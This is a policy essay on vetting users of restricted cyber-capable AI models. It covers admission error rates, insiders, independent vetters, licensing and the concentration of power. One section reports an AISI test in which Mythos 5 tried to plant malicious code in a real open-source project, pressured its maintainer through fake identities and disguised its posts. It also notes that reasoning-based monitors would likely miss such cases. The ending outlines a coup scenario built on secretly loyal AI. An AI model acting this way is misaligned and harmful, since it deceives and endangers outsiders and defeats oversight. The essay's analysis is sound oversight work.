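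The example also assumes that everyone applies only once, but a malicious applicant refused by one developer can try another. Similarly, a buyer in the shell-company experiment needed only about ten attempts to find a firm that didn't ask for identification. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 41 of the 100 would gain access from at least one developer within five attempts.

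Nobody has measured the 90% for an AI program. The 15% is at least plausible, since human experts misjudged 11% of customer profiles in the DNA-screening experiment, although that figure includes both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected customers.

### What the restricted model adds

A misuser whom the program keeps out can still use some other model. The benefit of vetting is therefore

$$\text{misuse averted} = K \times (h_{\text{restricted}} - h_{\text{alternative}})$$

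where $K$ is the number of misusers kept out, $h_{\text{restricted}}$ is the harm each could do with the restricted model, and $h_{\text{alternative}}$ is the harm each could do with the best model available anyway. That could be an open-weight model, or the public version of the restricted model with its safeguards partly defeated. $K$ is 90 in the example, plus anyone who expected a refusal and never applied. Nobody can count that second group, so a program that deters people well may look as if it has little to do.

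The difference in harm shrinks because the restricted model stays as it is while the alternatives improve. Suppose open-weight models trail by seven months, the longer of AISI's recent estimates for cybersecurity, and the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If harm is proportional to task length, the share of the restricted model's ability that a misuser cannot get elsewhere, $m$ months after its release, is

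$$1 - 2^{-(7-m)/4.7}$$

Keeping a misuser out at release prevents 64% as much harm as it would if that person had no alternative to the model. The figure falls to 45% after three months, 26% after five, and zero after seven. Keeping out 90 misusers therefore prevents as much harm as keeping out 58 people with no alternative at release, 40 after three months, and 23 after five.

The real decline is unlikely to be this smooth. A model that can almost complete an attack may be of little use to a criminal, but the next one may complete it, so a single release could remove most of the benefit. Each new restricted model also opens a new gap, so a program can stay useful for years even though its restriction on any one model lasts only months.

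The harm from refusing honest applicants shrinks in the same way, because they can also use the alternative. In the example, the program refuses 33 honest applicants for every misuser it keeps out. That is worthwhile if the misuser would do more harm than those 33 people would have prevented, which is plausible for someone who attacks hospitals but much less plausible for someone who defaces websites. The stricter admission rule refuses 398 more honest applicants for each additional misuser it keeps out. Admitting a misuser and refusing an honest applicant both do the most damage in the first weeks after release, when reviewers are also likely to have the longest queue.

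### Approved users who turn to crime

Vetting assesses applicants' intentions when they apply, and these can change. Peter Williams would have passed almost any check. He worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s, according to Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, and later joined a firm that became part of the US defense contractor L3Harris Trenchant. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that over three years he stole eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under written contracts that included follow-on support.

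The company promoted Williams to general manager while he was stealing from it. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he blamed anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money trouble in a letter to the court before his sentencing. He had reason to present himself sympathetically, but if the letter is even partly true, an application form would be unlikely to reveal such causes, especially years in advance.

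Three other men worked in incident response, one of the first uses that Anthropic's lowest cyber tier permits. The Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* states that Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino used ransomware against several American victims in 2023. They gave the ransomware's administrators 20% of the proceeds in exchange for the software. One victim paid about $1.2 million, and the attackers caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office.

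Martino negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of their victims. He sold five clients' negotiating positions to the people extorting them, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Martin joined the same employer after the conspiracy had begun, so the employer's hiring checks apparently did not stop him.

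These four convictions don't show how common such people are. In the worked example, if even one honest user in a thousand turned to crime each year, that would add another 17 misusers, as many as account theft does. Security keys would not stop them, because they would be logging in to their own accounts.

Monitoring would catch some of them, and a developer that hosts the model is better placed to monitor than Williams's employer was. But someone in his position wouldn't need to ask the model for anything unusual. He could copy exploits that his colleagues had made with it for legitimate customers, and the developer would see only approved work in its logs. Protection against that has to come from his employer's own controls, such as the kind of access reviews that OpenAI's biology program requires. These controls are weakest against senior staff such as Williams, who came to run the business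 he was stealing from.

### Capable applicants with thin records

Reviewers need evidence they can check, so they tend to favor visible credentials, such as the accreditations and credit for finding security flaws that Anthropic accepts for its middle cyber tier. A self-taught researcher with no employer normally cannot qualify for the upper tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, even if they are skilled and honest.

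Newcomers to security research may also need a restricted model to build the track record that would qualify them to use it. They have traditionally made their names by finding flaws that others missed. Approved users now find thousands of flaws with restricted models, which probably leaves fewer of the easier ones for people with weaker tools.

Visible credentials would also have favored Williams and the three incident responders. Credentials are useful evidence that a person has skill and something to lose, but they are weaker evidence of honesty than reviewers might hope.

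No developer appears to have published its rate of false rejections, but most refusals could be mistakes because malicious applicants are so rare. In the worked example, the program refuses 3,075 people, and 97% of them are honest. For even half the refusals to be correct, the program would have to turn away fewer than 0.5% of honest applicants. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that someone is malicious, and if developers shared lists of rejected applicants, most people on those lists would be there by mistake.

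If everyone the program refused got an independent second review with the same error rates, the number of honest applicants refused would fall from 2,985 to 448. The program would also admit nine more malicious applicants, nearly doubling the number of malicious users. That tradeoff looks good for a tier that adds modest capability, but probably not for one that offers exploits against power grids. Anthropic already allows a kind of second review by letting rejected applicants reapply.

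### AISI's July test of Mythos 5

Even an honest user may run a model that attacks people the user never meant to harm. This happened in July 2026 to AISI, which is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and internet access deliberately left on.

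An agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same test, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

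The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behavior began on July 25, but the alert did not come until July 28. AISI then shut down the runs within an hour. Nobody had set up a monitor for the test itself, so the alert came from general network monitoring, which detected traffic through the Tor anonymity network.

AISI accepts part of the blame. It had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and a faulty prompt in some runs suggested that the task could not be solved within its intended scope. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

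In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. They went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and the internet was real. Then they let it continue with simulated tools so that it could do no damage. Despite these edits, it continued the attack in every sample. After about four edits, it usually acknowledged when asked directly that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

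The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for the other four, including 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Every scenario began with a record of failed attempts at a hard task, so these rates do not describe ordinary work. The improvement in newer Claude models is encouraging but hard to interpret, because they more often recognized the scenarios as tests.

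The company does not sell AISI's setup, and its customers work under different conditions. The setup is still closer to what approved users get than to what the public gets, because Mythos customers work without some of Fable's safeguards. Penetration testers also have good reasons to give an agent a hard task and a live connection.

AISI was not the only tester to have this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests built by one of the company's evaluation partners. The partner had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such events seem rare, at least in its own records.

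The 16,915 honest users in the worked example are therefore also a source of risk. Checking their identity and purpose doesn't reduce that risk, but checking their security can help if the developer confirms that they can isolate an agent, restrict the addresses it can reach, and stop it quickly. Anthropic already requires organizations in its middle tier to limit outbound network traffic. That requirement would probably have done more to prevent the harm AISI risked than further questions about AISI's intentions.

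Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning may miss such cases. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

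### The data outsiders would need

A developer could let outsiders judge its program by publishing four numbers for each tier every year: approvals, refusals, revocations and confirmed cases of misuse. Approvals and refusals would show how selective the tier is. Revocations would show whether the developer acts on what it learns after approving a user, provided it separates revocations for misuse from those caused by expired contracts or technical errors like the one that affected Daybreak Blue.

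The breakdown by tier matters because the overall misuse rate can hide a higher rate in the upper tier, where misuse does the most damage. Suppose a program has 2,000 approved organizations and eight confirmed cases of misuse, a rate of 0.4%. If six of those cases come from the 300 organizations in the upper tier, the rate there is 2%.

Developers should also report the cause of each confirmed case and the time between the first misuse and its discovery. A dishonest applicant, a stolen account, an employee whose intentions changed after vetting and an agent that exceeded its instructions call for different remedies, and a single combined figure doesn't show which are needed. The time to discovery would show how long a thief or an insider can expect to operate. It would also help to know whether the developer found the case itself or learned of it from a victim or a journalist.

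A count of zero misuse cases would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nobody misused the model or that nobody noticed. To help tell which, developers can plant simulated misuse in approved accounts and publish the share their monitors catch. They can also test admissions with undercover applicants like those who tested DNA makers and company-formation firms. If 20 of 200 fake malicious applicants got in, the true admission rate for such applicants would probably be between 6% and 14%. A second team could review a random sample of refusals to estimate how many were wrong.

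Developers have some good reasons to withhold data about their access tiers. Figures for a tier with very few customers could reveal who they are, and detailed accounts of how the developer caught someone would help the next attacker. Publishing the figures as ranges, after a delay of several months, would address most of these concerns. NIH has published approvals and violations for its genetic data without apparent damage to the program, and a yearly count of refusals would give an attacker almost no useful information.

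## Who should do the vetting

Published figures would show how well developers vet users, but others could also do the vetting or supervise it. Developers could rely on an independent body to vet users for them. A law could require developers to vet users under a supervisor, as banks must vet their customers. The state could also license users itself.

To compare these arrangements, imagine a twelve-person company in Kenya that makes patient-record software for hospitals. It wants to use a restricted model to find flaws in its product and write exploits that prove which ones are serious. The company is honest, and its work matters because one flaw could expose the records of every hospital it serves. But it has no security accreditation or certified testers, and it knows nobody at an AI company.

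### The developer decides

Today the company would have to apply to each developer separately. Anthropic aims to review applications for its lowest cyber tier within two days, and that tier would let the company check whether flaws are real. The company would need the middle tier to write exploits, and Anthropic expects small firms without accreditation to have two certified testers for that tier. OpenAI publishes fewer fixed requirements for its upper tier, so the company couldn't predict whether it would get in.

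The developer knows the model best and is best placed to monitor what customers do with it and suspend them quickly. But it knows much less about applicants, and may have little more than a form and a website to judge them by.

The developer also earns money from approvals. This gives it a reason to accept a large customer with weak answers, and to refuse the Kenyan company, whose fees may not cover a careful review. Some applicants are also hard to refuse because the developer depends on them. The first companies that OpenAI named as participants in April included Nvidia and Oracle, which supply it with chips and data centers. Many others depend on their products, so an impartial vetter would probably have chosen them too, and outsiders cannot tell whether the business relationship mattered.

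Other applicants are the developer's rivals. Anthropic sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, and also decides which security firms may build Mythos into theirs. So far, it has admitted some large competitors. Google and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, were launch partners in Project Glasswing. A startup with a competing scanner has less to offer Anthropic in return. If Anthropic refused it, the startup would struggle to find out whether the reason was security or competition.

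Four employees of the cable company Comcast argue in an essay for Aspen Digital that developers should not decide alone who gets early access. No developer knows all the technology that the electricity, communications and finance sectors depend on, so its choices will leave gaps. Unexplained choices can also give one company an advantage over its competitors. The essay's model is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a manufacturer about a flaw before making it public. Before this became customary, some researchers published flaws immediately and some manufacturers denied them. The Comcast employees want similar public rules, though not a licensing regime, to set who is eligible for early access, what participants must do in return, and what happens to those who misuse it.

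Comcast could plausibly apply for access, so it would benefit from rules that favor large infrastructure companies. Still, with public criteria, the Kenyan company could at least see what it lacks. The proposed coordinators would help it less because they are American bodies, such as NIST and the councils through which US industries work with their government.

### An independent body vouches for the applicant

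*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes delegated vetting for biological design tools. A researcher would apply through a university, company or public laboratory, which would confirm the researcher's identity and purpose. The tool's host would decide which institutions to trust, and would demand more of them for riskier tools. It would also refuse anyone on a government sanctions or terrorism list. If a researcher misused the tool, the institution that vouched for them would lose standing with the host.

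Only the host can see how a researcher uses the tool, but it doesn't know the researcher as the institution does, so the two have to share more than a yes or no on whether the researcher is approved. Suppose a tool produces a sequence that resembles part of a virus. Feldman and colleagues would let the work continue if the user had declared a project on influenza vaccines, but would investigate further if the declared project was about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. The host can make this comparison only if the institution has told it the project's purpose.

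Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution rarely need such tools, because testing a design requires a laboratory. That is reasonable for biology, but computer security work often requires only a laptop. Small firms could find an established institution to sponsor them, or pay a specialist company to vet them. One of the Kenyan company's hospitals might sponsor it. The hospital knows the company and wants the software to be secure, but it probably couldn't judge a plan for writing exploits.

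A paid vetter could judge the plan, but it would have a conflict of interest much like the developer's. If applicants choose and pay the vetter, they will prefer one that approves nearly everyone. Developers could reduce this problem by requiring vetters to charge the same fee whether they approve or refuse an applicant, and by no longer recognizing vetters whose approved users cause harm.

### How IBBIS shares sensitive data

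Delegated vetting already exists for one set of biological data. A Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether the software that screens DNA orders would catch dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers helped the software's makers fix the weaknesses they found, but some of the study's material could still have helped an attacker. *Science*'s reviewers wanted details that the researchers had withheld. The researchers and the journal agreed that IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that also writes guidance for DNA makers, would control access to the sensitive material.

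Under the procedure described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a researcher sends IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement tailored to the material they requested, which includes a promise not to disclose that material. IBBIS can lift the restrictions if the danger passes, and another trusted organization would take over if IBBIS closed.

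The restricted material has three tiers. In a Microsoft podcast, Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the researchers asked how much each item would help someone who already had the public tools. They judged the redesigned sequences alone to be the least helpful, the sequences with their screening results more helpful, and the complete software the most helpful.

IBBIS starts by assuming that most applicants should succeed. Alexanian describes the approach as one "not of what gets you in but what gets you out". An applicant without an institutional affiliation can offer a good explanation instead. Unlike OpenAI's identity check in August, IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and invites them to reply if they disagree.

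IBBIS is not fully independent of the study. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Alexanian among the contributors, and Microsoft pays for the access program. But the money comes from an endowment, so IBBIS earns nothing extra from an approval and doesn't have to ask Microsoft for money each year. Developers who want an independent vetter could fund one the same way.

The public accounts date from the program's launch and don't include the number of requests, approvals or refusals. They do suggest that such a system can take a long time to design. The software's makers fixed the first weakness within two weeks, but the researchers spent at least another year and a half deciding what to publish and how. Carter and Butchello describe an unnamed organization, apparently IBBIS, that was planning this kind of system and expected staff time and legal fees to be a major difficulty.

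Vetting users of AI models would be harder in some ways than the vetting IBBIS does. IBBIS controls a fixed set of data that interests a small group of specialists, while a cybersecurity program attracts thousands of applicants and the models change every few months. But an AI developer can keep monitoring users after someone else has approved them, whereas IBBIS cannot watch what researchers do with the files they receive. NTI announced in early 2026 that it would work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access to biological models, which may show whether an outside body can keep up with vetting for AI models.

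### A legal duty and a supervisor

The law could leave vetting to developers but set minimum checks and have a supervisor inspect their work, as it does for banks. Toh and Jain's proposed tiered access model for AI leans toward this approach by having regulators define the tiers. The main advantage is that a developer couldn't win customers by skipping checks. The supervisor could also send false applications to every developer and compare the results.

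The Kenyan company would then face similar minimum requirements everywhere, and the law could entitle it to an explanation and an appeal if it were refused. But developers might still refuse it, as banks drop some lawful customers, because the expected penalties exceed the profit. Suppose the company would bring a developer $6,000 a year and cost $2,000 to check. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a crime that leads to a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty is $10,000, and the developer loses $6,000 on average by accepting the company. If the law penalized developers for skipping checks but not for honest mistakes, a careful developer would make $4,000.

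Feldman and colleagues prefer a voluntary system because developers and institutions could start immediately, without a new law. The Comcast employees also think public rules can work without heavy regulation. Both proposals would be quicker to adopt but, like voluntary DNA screening, could not bind a company that didn't join.

A legal duty could also reduce privacy. If developers had to secretly report suspicious customers, as banks do, security firms could end up in government files for doing their normal work. Writing an exploit looks suspicious to anyone who doesn't know who owns the target.

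### The state licenses users

Governments have intelligence that companies can't buy. For example, they may know that a respectable firm works for a foreign spy agency, or that the police are investigating its owner. They can also learn about a model early if its developer gives them access under the June executive order.

This knowledge probably wouldn't help the Kenyan company much. An American licensing office is unlikely to have a file on it, and the lack of one proves nothing. Kenyan officials could know more, but the Americans would have to decide whether to trust them. The company might also be reluctant to tell a foreign government that it expects to find serious flaws in hospital software. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees similarly warned that foreign scientists might have difficulty using a platform run by the US government.

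A government may also favor its own country. When the Commerce Department began to restore access to Mythos 5 in June, it started with American organizations. A government may even punish critics. Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing this, though the courts disagreed about whether it had. Anthropic was a supplier in that dispute, but officials who can refuse a license could put similar pressure on a user.

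Licensing could also be slow. US export license applications took 62 days on average in 2025. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, a wait that long would use up about 30% to 50% of a defender's head start. OpenAI made a similar objection to the limits on GPT-5.6.

The argument for licensing is stronger for the few applicants who want to test power grids or flight systems by attacking them. Officials can examine such a small group closely, as they already do together with Anthropic for its top tier, and one wrong approval could be disastrous.

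### Dividing the work

The table compares the arrangements as the Kenyan company would experience them.

| | Developer | Independent body | Legal duty and supervisor | State license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Best | Depends on what developers share | Same as the developer's | Good for models the state has tested |
| Knowledge of the applicant | Mostly what the applicant submits | Good within its own field or country | Same, plus any warnings from the supervisor | Intelligence and police records, little on small foreign firms |
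| Incentives | Earns from approvals, may compete with applicants | Depends on who pays | Fear of penalties, which can exclude small customers | Security, but also foreign policy and politics |
| Consistency between developers | Low | High if all accept its decisions | Common minimum | High |
| Appeal | Up to the developer | Up to the body, IBBIS allows a reply | The law can require it | The law can require it, the June order gives no right to sue |
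| Privacy | Developer holds the application and often the requests | Body needs the application but not the requests | Supervisor may see both | State holds the application |
| Speed | Two days to more than two weeks at Anthropic | Untested at scale | Probably slower for risky applicants | Possibly months |

It makes sense to divide the work among several bodies, because none is best at all of it. An independent body could confirm the applicant's identity and plans, while the developer chooses the model, monitors its use and suspends access if necessary. A law could require minimum checks and guarantee rejected applicants an explanation and an appeal. Governments could warn about particular people but help decide only the most dangerous cases. For the Kenyan company, the independent body might be Kenya's national computer emergency team, which is more likely than a developer in San Francisco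 to know local software firms.

### One approval for every developer

If several developers trusted the same body, they could accept its approval as a shared credential. The Kenyan company would then apply once instead of sending the same documents to every developer. The body could also afford a more thorough review if the developers shared the cost.

The obvious danger is that one mistaken approval gives a malicious applicant access to every model. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier worked example, in which a review admits 10% of malicious applicants and refuses 15% of honest ones. It shows what happens when every applicant wants access to three developers' models.

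| | Honest applicants with at least one model | Honest applicants with all three | Malicious applicants with at least one model | Malicious applicants with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate reviews | 99.7% | 61% | 27% | 0.1% |
| One shared review | 85% | 85% | 10% | 10% |

The shared review keeps more malicious applicants out entirely, because they get one chance instead of three, but those who pass get access to every model. It is safer if one model is enough for an attack, and more dangerous if attackers gain a lot by using several, for instance by dividing an attack so that no developer sees the whole plan. Among honest applicants, those who need only one model are worse off, because 15% of them now have none. A shared credential therefore needs a better appeal process than any single developer's program does.

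These figures assume that separate reviewers make independent mistakes. But a forged document that fools one reviewer may well fool the others, so the results of separate reviews would be closer to those of a shared one.

To limit the damage from theft, the shared credential can certify that someone has passed the review without serving as a login. Each developer would issue its own accounts and set its own security requirements, so a thief who took over an account at OpenAI would not automatically get into Anthropic's models. The credential should also state the approved purpose and expire after a fixed period.

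Developers would have to decide what happens when one of them detects misuse. Canceling the credential everywhere stops an attacker quickly, but a false alarm would cut off an honest hospital supplier from every model. A better rule would be for the developer that detected the misuse to suspend the user's access to its own models and alert the other developers, which could then check their own records.

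Companies already have some means of sharing such alerts. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, describes an agreement under which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum, an industry body, runs the agreement. Meserole doesn't mention shared decisions about customers. He also asks for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Competitors that jointly refuse a customer could be accused of an illegal boycott under antitrust law. Letting an independent body decide, with each developer free to disagree, would probably reduce that risk.

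### Customers who come through a platform

Many companies reach a model through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, or through a reseller that builds it into another service. The platform has the customer's contract and payment details, while the developer may see little more than the platform's traffic. Fraudsters have exploited this, including the resellers who ran some of their false Claude accounts through cloud platforms.

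A cloud platform could also be a good vetter. If the Kenyan company has run its software on one for years, the platform has records of its payments and administrators. It can also confirm that the company controls the servers it wants to test, if they are on the same platform, which AI developers find very hard to check. The drawback is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make AI models, so they would learn which defenders prefer a competitor's.

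The developer could keep the final decision and have the platform enforce it. The platform would attach a fixed customer number to each request, but not the customer's name. The developer could then recognize an attack spread over many requests, and would ask for the name only if it found something suspicious. It could also suspend only that customer. Without these numbers, a developer that detected an attacker among a reseller's 500 customers would have to cut off all 500 or trust the reseller to identify the attacker.

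A dishonest reseller could still give one attacker many numbers, so developers would need to audit resellers, for instance by posing as customers to check whether the reseller vets them and labels their requests correctly.

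## Whether privileged access concentrates power

Whoever does the vetting, the result is that some organizations have a capability others lack. This could shift power toward them, and toward the people who choose them, even if no approved user ever commits a crime. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The restricted capability gives its holders a real advantage over everyone else.
2. Few organizations hold it.
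3. The holders can use it against other people's interests.
4. Outsiders can't detect or correct such use.

Privileged access gives the clearest advantage in building exploits. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built more than five times as many working exploits for the Linux kernel as researchers had with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The advantage is smaller for finding flaws, because anyone can now search source code with Claude Fable 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

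Few of the organizations that could use these capabilities have access to them. If at least 200,000 organizations and individuals need advanced cyber tools, as Anthropic's June estimate implies, Project Glasswing reached at most one in a thousand of them at the time, and OpenAI's 2,000 approvals by September covered at most one in a hundred. More organizations gain access as rival developers catch up, but only to models that are already several months old.

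Whether holders of privileged access can harm others depends on who they are. A bank that scans its own software mostly protects its customers. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a common operating system can report it to the manufacturer, or keep it secret and use it to spy on the system's users.

The cases most strongly support the premise about outsiders. Anthropic apparently learned from journalists that strangers were using Mythos Preview. The US government has withheld all 60 pages of records on its release framework. No developer publishes how often approved users misuse its models.

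### The kingmaker criticism

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued on June 9 that privileged access concentrates commercial power. For decades, security companies competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also compete on access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the two developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone, while both are considering going public.

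The lobbying shows that companies expected an advantage, but not that they got one. A hospital with access may suffer fewer break-ins, which does little harm to other hospitals unless attackers turn to them instead. A security vendor's access harms its competitors more directly, because the vendor can sell a better product than they can. OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Network lets customers buy more than 35 products and partner-operated services that use OpenAI's cyber models. A startup outside the network has to compete with these products using a weaker model, or a public one that refuses part of the work. Customers may also take a vendor's approval for access as a sign that its product is good, although the developer assessed the vendor's trustworthiness, not the product.

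Nobody appears to have measured whether approved vendors have taken customers from others. The criticism was stronger in June, when Anthropic was still choosing each Mythos user itself. The company has since published criteria and opened applications. But OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group it chose, and in a market where a model generation lasts a few months, those customers may have won contracts before their competitors could apply.

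### Which countries get access

Access has also spread unevenly between countries, reaching the United States and its closest intelligence partners first. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-5.4-Cyber to US agencies and briefing the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Britain's AISI was already testing Mythos Preview.

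European Union bodies had to ask for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A week later, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model and began contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. At the end of the month, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described ENISA as the first EU agency to get the model. Europe may have benefited from having two developers to talk to.

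ENISA needed about three more months to begin testing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the EU first had to arrange secure access on its side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* also cites uncertainty over how much access an American company would have to EU systems when European bodies used its model. While the talks were under way, the US Commerce Department's directive cut off all foreign users. ENISA eventually got Mythos 5 for defensive use only, and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. AISI reportedly did not have 5.1 at that point either.

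| Body | Access | When |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Mythos Preview | By April |
| AISI | Mythos Preview, for testing | By April |
| CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency | Mythos Preview | June |
| European Commission | Offer of OpenAI's new model | May |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, for defensive use | By September |
| Government of Ukraine | Offer of OpenAI's Daybreak, for civilian infrastructure | September |
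| NATO | Glasswing membership, then OpenAI's most advanced cyber model | By September, then November |

Organizations that joined Glasswing in June had a head start of about five months, and ENISA lost more than half of that time waiting. Anthropic was responsible for only part of the delay.

On September 23, OpenAI offered to work with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to help teams find flaws in civilian systems and develop and test fixes. The access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. Ukraine's incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a British defense think tank, told the BBC that technology companies help Ukraine partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return. Ukraine already had AI tools from Google and others, so OpenAI's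 offer added a supplier rather than making the country depend on one.

Most countries have no trusted-access arrangement. Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion, though it said it intended to reach many more. It does not sell Claude in China. A government that has not been offered access can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it then depends on a Chinese company's decisions about what to release next.

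Even countries with access have little assurance of keeping it, because the US government can cut them off, as it did in June. The Commission and ENISA are planning a European scheme for structured access, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. That should shorten the next negotiation, but Europe would still be testing models that another government can withdraw.

### Intelligence and military use

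The best-supported claim about secret use is that American intelligence agencies ran Mythos against their own classified networks. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that a US official told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood and that this was an authorized test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that finding a weakness within hours is different from exploiting it within hours. The official who described the test to the Associated Press claimed only that Mythos found weaknesses within hours.

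The evidence for offensive use is thinner. The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt it. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks but did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first tested its own systems, then Microsoft's, and then began to explore attacks. It is unconfirmed whether the NSA has used Mythos in a real attack.

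These reports are striking because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff personally approved the arrangement. The agencies were short of the newest Nvidia chips, and Mythos could run on older ones. The two sides were finalizing a contract that would bar the model from processing Americans' data. That is an important limit on domestic spying, but outsiders could not check whether the agency kept to it.

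OpenAI's military work is more public. After its agreement with the Pentagon, the company said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services (domain-b, *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*). Daybreak's approved users include defense organizations and law enforcement agencies. In November, NATO staff built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help during an exercise (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

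CISA, which protects civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, still lacked Mythos Preview in late April, when the NSA already had it (Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). CISA got full access around June 10, still without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The reasons for the delay are unknown, and the administration had been cutting CISA's capacity for a year, so this doesn't show that anyone deliberately put spying ahead of defense.

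The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. Its director decides which models fall under the June executive order, and the agency benefits when flaws in common software stay unrepaired, because it can use them to break into foreign networks. It also has to protect American national security systems that run much of the same software, and the public can't see which interest prevails.

### How exclusive access could help someone seize power

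The gravest worry is that a government, or the leaders of an AI company, could use capabilities that nobody else has to take or keep power illegitimately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, sets out how. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn the public. AI that can do these people's jobs would remove that check. The report describes three ways this could happen:

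- A head of state or military commander replaces staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone inside an AI company trains a model to be secretly loyal to them. The model passes its safety tests, the armed forces install it, and it later obeys its hidden master.
- A few people at a company or in government have sole use of AI that far exceeds human ability in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power until nobody can stop them.

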